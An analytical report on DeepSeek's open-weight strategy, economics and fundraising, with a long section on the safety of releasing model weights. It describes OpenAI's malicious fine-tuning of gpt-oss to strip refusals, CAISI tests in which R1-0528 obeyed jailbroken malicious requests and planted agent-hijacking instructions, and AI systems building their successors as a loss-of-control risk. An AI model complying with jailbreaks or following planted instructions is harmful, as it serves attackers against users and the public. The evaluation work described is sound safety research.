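On 20 October 2026 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve V4.1-Flash to its own customers. If low running costs protect an open model, DeepSeek was giving away part of that protection. It also released a tool that makes other companies' installations behave like its own API. Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026) reported that the company promised to publish the equivalent code for future models. This fits what Liang had told the investors in May, when he said he worried only that others would get the details wrong and run his models badly or expensively, not that they would compete with him.

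*DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services* (Riley, 2026) reports that DeepSeek held back two important parts, the code that manages its cache and the code that balances work between machines, because both were too closely tied to its internal systems. DeepSeek did publish an explanation of how they work. It had given the same reason in April 2025 for not releasing its serving software as a whole, adding that a small research team could not maintain a large open-source project.

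The cache greatly affects DeepSeek's costs. Kong reported that on average 96 percent of the input DeepSeek receives is text it has already processed, so it can reuse stored results. A competitor that reuses less has to do more computation for the same revenue. DeepSeek may well be telling the truth about its internal systems, but it still kept private some of the code that would help others most.

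DeepSeek also disclosed that each chip brings in 38 dollars an hour at its cheaper off-peak prices. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* puts the cost of a B300, a recent Nvidia Blackwell chip, at 2.26 dollars an hour for a very large owner and 4.25 dollars for a retail renter. If DeepSeek's chips are similar, its revenue is about seventeen times an owner's cost and nine times a renter's, both well above the sixfold margin that Liang said would keep competitors out. A company renting at retail could charge the same price as DeepSeek, serve an eighth as much per chip, and still roughly break even.

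That comparison is too favorable to the renter, who would also need enough customers to keep the chips busy all day. The smallest installation that DeepSeek considers efficient has 128 chips, which would cost about 13,000 dollars a day at the retail rate, more than hobbyists could afford but within reach of cloud companies. SemiAnalysis also found that outsiders using vLLM, a free program for running models, could serve the larger V4-Pro for between 0.9 and 1.6 cents per million tokens. At least one outside host, DeepInfra (unconnected with DeepInfer), offers the October version of V4.1-Flash. Liang's argument therefore seems to depend less on a gap in running costs than he told the investors, and more on DeepSeek's large and steady traffic.

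### What outside money has changed

In 2024 Liang had no plans to raise money in the short term. He said that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the ban on shipments of advanced chips. Two years later the company raised more than 150 billion yuan in about six months. Levi Li (2026), in *DeepSeek eyes US$70 billion valuation and Shanghai IPO*, attributed the change to rising computing costs, but Liang told the investors that chips were so hard to buy that DeepSeek would do very well to spend even 20 billion yuan in 2026. He also said that 50 billion would not be enough to train a model as large as the biggest American ones.

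The first round closed in June 2026 at about 51 billion yuan and valued the company at nearly 400 billion. According to TMTPost's *消息称DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO*, Liang supplied about 20 billion himself, making him the largest investor, ahead of Tencent and the battery maker CATL, which put in about 5 billion. DeepSeek opened a second round within weeks but suspended it in July, after the transcript had spread online. Fan and Li (2026) reported in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that the suspension came partly from Liang's frustration over the reports of his remarks. His willingness to suspend the round suggests that he did not urgently need the cash.

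The round resumed and grew from a target of 50 billion yuan to about 105.5 billion. DeepSeek has not announced the sum, but the company register was updated by 20 November. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reported that the round valued the company at about 615.5 billion yuan and gave the new investors, including Tencent, CATL, China Mobile and the phone maker Vivo, a 17.3 percent stake. If everyone within a round paid the same price, outsiders from both rounds now own roughly a quarter of DeepSeek. That would leave Liang's side firmly in control, unless the investors have negotiated special rights.

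Demand for the second round was about twice what DeepSeek had planned for, yet Kong reported that the valuation before the new money stayed at around 500 billion yuan. Liang seems to have cared more about who invested than about getting the highest price. He had told the first group of investors that he picked them because their interests were close to DeepSeek's and they were not hostile to it. Fan and Li also reported that he promised investors in at least one meeting to keep developing open-source models.

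DeepSeek's business has nevertheless changed since the money arrived. Zhang Jingwei (张经纬, 2026) reported in *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* that in August DeepSeek raised its API prices overall and introduced higher prices for busy hours. On 1 November it began charging developers 5 yuan per thousand requests for web search and page retrieval. Charging more at busy hours is a sensible way to ration scarce chips, and DeepSeek still sells no subscriptions to consumers. But a general price rise is hard to reconcile with the price cut that Liang said his staff had cheered.

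The company has also begun to invest in robotics, which Liang put last on his route to AGI. It bought 141 million yuan of shares in the robot maker Unitree in August and led a funding round for Winverse AI, a start-up that builds models to control robots. These sums are tiny compared with what it raised. Zhang sees the investments partly as a defence against general models like OpenAI's, which are beginning to control robots too.

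Revenue has grown faster than Liang forecast. In May he thought business customers might bring in several hundred million dollars a year, and that one billion would roughly cover all of DeepSeek's costs, including research. By October, according to Kong, annualised revenue had doubled from under 500 million dollars to one billion in about three months. Costs must have risen too, since the company was hiring quickly and buying every chip it could get at a reasonable price. Still, revenue grew while the models were free to download, which fits Liang's prediction about by-products.

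DeepSeek is also preparing to sell shares to the public. It hired CITIC Securities to arrange a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, according to a Reuters report carried in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). In September a former partner at Hillhouse's venture fund joined as chief financial officer. Kong reported that DeepSeek planned to file a prospectus at the end of 2026 and list in 2027. It apparently had not filed by late November.

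At the May meeting an investor asked Liang how he would balance pure research against the demands of public shareholders. He thought he could satisfy both, and said that if technical progress stopped, selling API access would probably be enough to support a listed company. Shareholders may ask why DeepSeek doesn't charge more, since he thinks doubling the price would nearly double revenue. A prospectus would also contain audited accounts, which would let outsiders check his ten-month payback figure for the first time.

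## Safety reasons for withholding a model, and Liang's silence on them

The disadvantages of publishing considered so far affect DeepSeek and its investors. Western laboratories and governments also ask how a release could harm everyone else if somebody misused the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) described two properties of open-weight models that make this question harder than it is for closed ones. The developer cannot take the weights back, because anyone with a copy can keep it and pass it on. Users can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples.

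A company that runs a closed model can cut off an abusive customer or correct a fault for everyone at once. DeepSeek can do both in its own app and API, but not for copies of V4 on other people's machines, and it usually can't see what those copies are doing.

### From staged release to marginal risk

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to deal with this problem in 2019. It feared that people would use GPT-2, its language model about a thousandth the size of V4-Pro, to mass-produce deceptive text. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This practice, called *staged release*, gives a developer time to watch for harm before the next stage. But each stage is irreversible, and the delay achieves little if somebody else publishes an equivalent model in the meantime.

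Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some models expected soon might be so dangerous that publishing them would do more harm than good. They said developers should withhold the weights of such models, at least at first, and seek the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving outside researchers controlled access.

The usual objection is that much of the feared harm was already possible. A model that explains how a disease spreads adds little danger if an encyclopedia explains it just as well. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed judging a release by its *marginal risk*, the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools allow. Their test has six steps, and they applied it to the use of AI to find flaws in software.

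| Step | Their answer for finding software flaws, early 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states find flaws and exploit them |
| 2. Risk without open models | Already present: an attacker needs only one flaw, and automated search tools are old |
| 3. Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for people who report flaws, and defenders' use of the same tools |
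| 4. Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model; closed providers also struggle to tell attackers from legitimate testers |
| 5. Ease of new defences | Fairly good, since defenders can use the models too |
| 6. Uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. Using the same steps, they judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. Open image models let people with no special skill make such images of a particular person, and a closed provider could have blocked many of those requests.

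The answer on software flaws was reasonable in early 2024 but is now badly out of date. Models have since become far better at this work, so the fourth and sixth steps need new answers with each generation. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their test cannot weigh risks against benefits or detect dangers nobody has thought of. The test is a way of organising evidence, which is often missing. They found that six of the seven earlier studies they examined had left the analysis incomplete. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with what is already available.

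### Disagreement in the United States

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided against it for the time being. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, received 332 public comments on the question. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act, partly by measuring how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones.

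If a closed model turns out to be good at something dangerous, that delay gives governments and software makers time to prepare before the first comparable open model is released. NTIA admitted that, under its approach, evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after somebody had released a model with the dangerous ability.

Meta has changed its position more than once. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. A year later, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision* described Meta's later turn to models it could keep private and charge for. As with the Chinese companies, it is hard to separate safety concerns from commercial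 motives.

In August 2026 Zuckerberg returned to openness with a different argument. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he wrote that safety depends on a balance of power, so the greatest danger is a few institutions controlling the strongest AI. He argued that one person with a superhuman hacking tool could break into almost anything, but if everybody had one, people would use it to repair their systems. This is plausible for software, provided that defenders can fix flaws before attackers use them. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because human bodies can't be patched like software. Zuckerberg was more tentative there and called for humility, since there are few precedents for judging the risk.

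Meta's practice is more cautious than one might expect from that argument. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that an independent board would have the power to approve the company's safety criteria for releases. In October, Meta published a model of 816 billion parameters. According to its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the company had given the model extra safety training because the weights would be open, and the model had met the release thresholds in Meta's own framework for the most severe risks. Meta published detailed results with the weights but left the full evaluation report for later, so outsiders could see the complete evidence only after the release had become irreversible.

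### How OpenAI attacked its own model

OpenAI did the most thorough published test of this kind before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Developers had usually measured how often a finished model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered that inadequate because an attacker can change the model. They did what an attacker might do and trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it.

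The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general ability. Then they trained it on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and on hacking competitions. OpenAI had cut some biology material in the original training data by about half, but the researchers found this had little effect on the model's performance in biology.

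The main question was whether the retrained gpt-oss reached a threshold OpenAI calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and OpenAI had already placed o3 below High. On outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, the retrained model was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1-0528 with browsing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reported that the company's internal safety advisers agreed the model had not reached High in biology, chemistry or hacking.

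OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to the open models people could already download: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. On most of the biology tests, one of them already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. DeepSeek's openness helped OpenAI justify its own release. Wallace and colleagues noted that they had not given the rival models the same hostile training and so had underestimated how dangerous those models could become.

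Comparing each release with earlier ones can let small increases in risk add up. If every new open model is 4 points more capable than the last, each developer can truthfully call the added risk small, yet after ten releases the total has risen by 40 points. A fixed limit such as High prevents this, at least for a developer that keeps to it. Without such a limit, the companies that publish first keep raising the baseline for everyone else.

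### What Liang has not discussed

Liang does not discuss misuse or loss of control in either of his interviews with Waves. ChinaTalk pointed out that DeepSeek's mission statement was unusual for a company pursuing AGI because it mentioned curiosity but not safety or the stakes for humanity. Liang's silence in 2023 and 2024 is easy to excuse, since Yu did not ask him about these subjects and DeepSeek's models were some way behind the best American ones.

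Liang's silence is harder to excuse in the May 2026 transcript, where AGI is the main topic and safety still does not come up. The main risk he describes is losing staff. He uses the word "restraint" (克制) more than twenty times, but he means commercial restraint, not withholding a model that might be too dangerous to release. He discusses hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things confidently, but treats it as a product fault that better training can reduce. None of the investors asked him about safety.

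Liang did talk at length about a stage on his route to AGI in which models help build their successors. He said DeepSeek wanted its next model to be useful first of all to DeepSeek, because that would speed up work on the one after it. He expected models to take over this work gradually, and presented this as the stage at which DeepSeek's work would become easy. Many Western safety researchers consider it the stage at which people are most likely to lose control of AI.

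Continual learning would also weaken the tests described above. A laboratory can test a model before releasing it, but if the model keeps learning afterwards, the results apply only to the version it tested. DeepSeek may face this problem early, since it is working on continual learning and intends to keep publishing.

### What tests of DeepSeek's models found

DeepSeek does some safety work, despite Liang's silence on the subject. Its paper on R1, which Nature published in September 2025, came with a long safety evaluation. The researchers rated the model's own safety as moderate, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024. They warned that attackers could *jailbreak* R1, or word requests to get around its refusals, and that its stronger reasoning would make the resulting dangerous plans more practical. They also acknowledged that further training by users could undo its protections.

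They gave a much better rating to R1 combined with DeepSeek's *risk control system*, a separate filter that checks conversations in DeepSeek's own service. A downloaded copy lacks that filter unless the user adds one. DeepSeek advised developers to do so, which helps when the developer is an honest business but doesn't stop attackers. Eight months after releasing the weights, DeepSeek had thus publicly acknowledged both of the problems that worry Western laboratories.

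An American evaluation published the same month was far less favourable. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, found that R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. Agents built on R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

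CAISI belongs to a government that sees DeepSeek as a rival, which is a reason to seek independent confirmation, although the jailbreak result fits what DeepSeek itself had written. Openness alone probably does not explain the gap, since one of the American models in the evaluation, gpt-oss, is also open. The 94 percent figure matters less for a determined attacker than it seems, because OpenAI's experiment showed that fine-tuning can remove refusals almost completely. The results matter more for casual misuse and for companies whose agents read email or web pages written by strangers.

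Both evaluations concern models from 2025 and provide little evidence of how safe V4.1-Flash is. They show that DeepSeek can measure these risks, but it has no public rule, comparable to OpenAI's High threshold or the one Meta says it applies, that connects the measurements to the decision to release.

### Caution in China and alarm in Washington

Other people in Chinese AI do discuss the risks of openness. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 3 November 2026, the DeepSeek engineer Gao Xi shared a session with Liu Dayiheng, who heads Alibaba's Qwen models. According to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster*, Gao said that in AI "the opponent is not other model developers but the passing time". Gao said AGI would benefit everyone, whoever built it, so it was natural to publish a better method immediately.

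Liu also favoured open models, which he said keep prices down and let people work with data that must stay on their own machines. But he said their main risks include that a release cannot be undone and that the model loses the protections surrounding a hosted one. He doubted that restricting open models would solve the problem and preferred laws, industry standards and security infrastructure. His position is close to NTIA's, while Gao shares Zuckerberg's confidence that wide access will turn out well.

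Chinese officials have raised similar concerns. The second version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in September 2025, lists open-sourcing among the sources of risk. Flaws in a published model can spread to everything built on it, and criminals can use the model to train malicious ones more easily. The framework also covers loss of human control. It is guidance and does not forbid DeepSeek from releasing models, but it makes Liang's silence hard to attribute to a lack of interest in the subject in China.

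In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called this use a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models instead. They object to dependence on China, so better safety testing by DeepSeek would probably not satisfy them.

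### Whether Liang's argument has a stopping point

The closest Western parallel to Liang's argument about recruiting comes from OpenAI in 2016. That January, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote to Elon Musk, then a backer of the new OpenAI, that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. He attached a blog post on the subject, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, wrote a reply to the post. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprinted Hassabis's message and Sutskever's reply. Sutskever accepted that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything could help someone unscrupulous with enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that until then sharing was the right strategy "in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes".

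Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange when Musk sued the company, to show that he had known it would not always share its work. In the body of its post, OpenAI ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment. VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* quoted those words from the copies of the emails OpenAI had posted.

Sutskever and Liang saw the same benefit in openness, but Sutskever expected to give it up. OpenAI later had commercial reasons to close its models as well, so the email doesn't prove that safety was the deciding reason. It does show that someone can value openness for recruiting and still set a limit to it. Sutskever also worried about sharing the science, whereas most of the tests above concern weights, and Liang publishes both. By his own account, the American laboratories have far more computing power, so they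 could use his methods to build larger models than he can.

Liang's reasoning gives him no grounds for withholding a model because it is dangerous. His premises about secrecy, the team and researchers' sense of achievement would apply equally to a dangerous model. The limits he has mentioned are commercial, such as needing a profit far above sixfold. Openness also earns a company respect, which a disaster traced to a DeepSeek model could destroy, but by then the company could not recall the weights.

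Liang's appeal to goodwill is a more promising basis for withholding a dangerous model, since a company that wants to be useful to the world has a reason not to publish something that would do great harm. He could add that limit without giving up anything else he has said, but in the transcript he cites goodwill only as a reason to publish.

Liang might reply that withholding a model is pointless because others will soon catch up. That is a good argument against relying on secrecy to protect profits, but a weaker one about safety, because even a six-month delay could be enough time to repair a great deal of software. Liang gave the investors estimates of China's lag behind the United States that ranged from six months to two years, and said he hoped to cut it to six months or even three. If he does and keeps publishing, the warning period that NTIA wanted to measure will also shrink.
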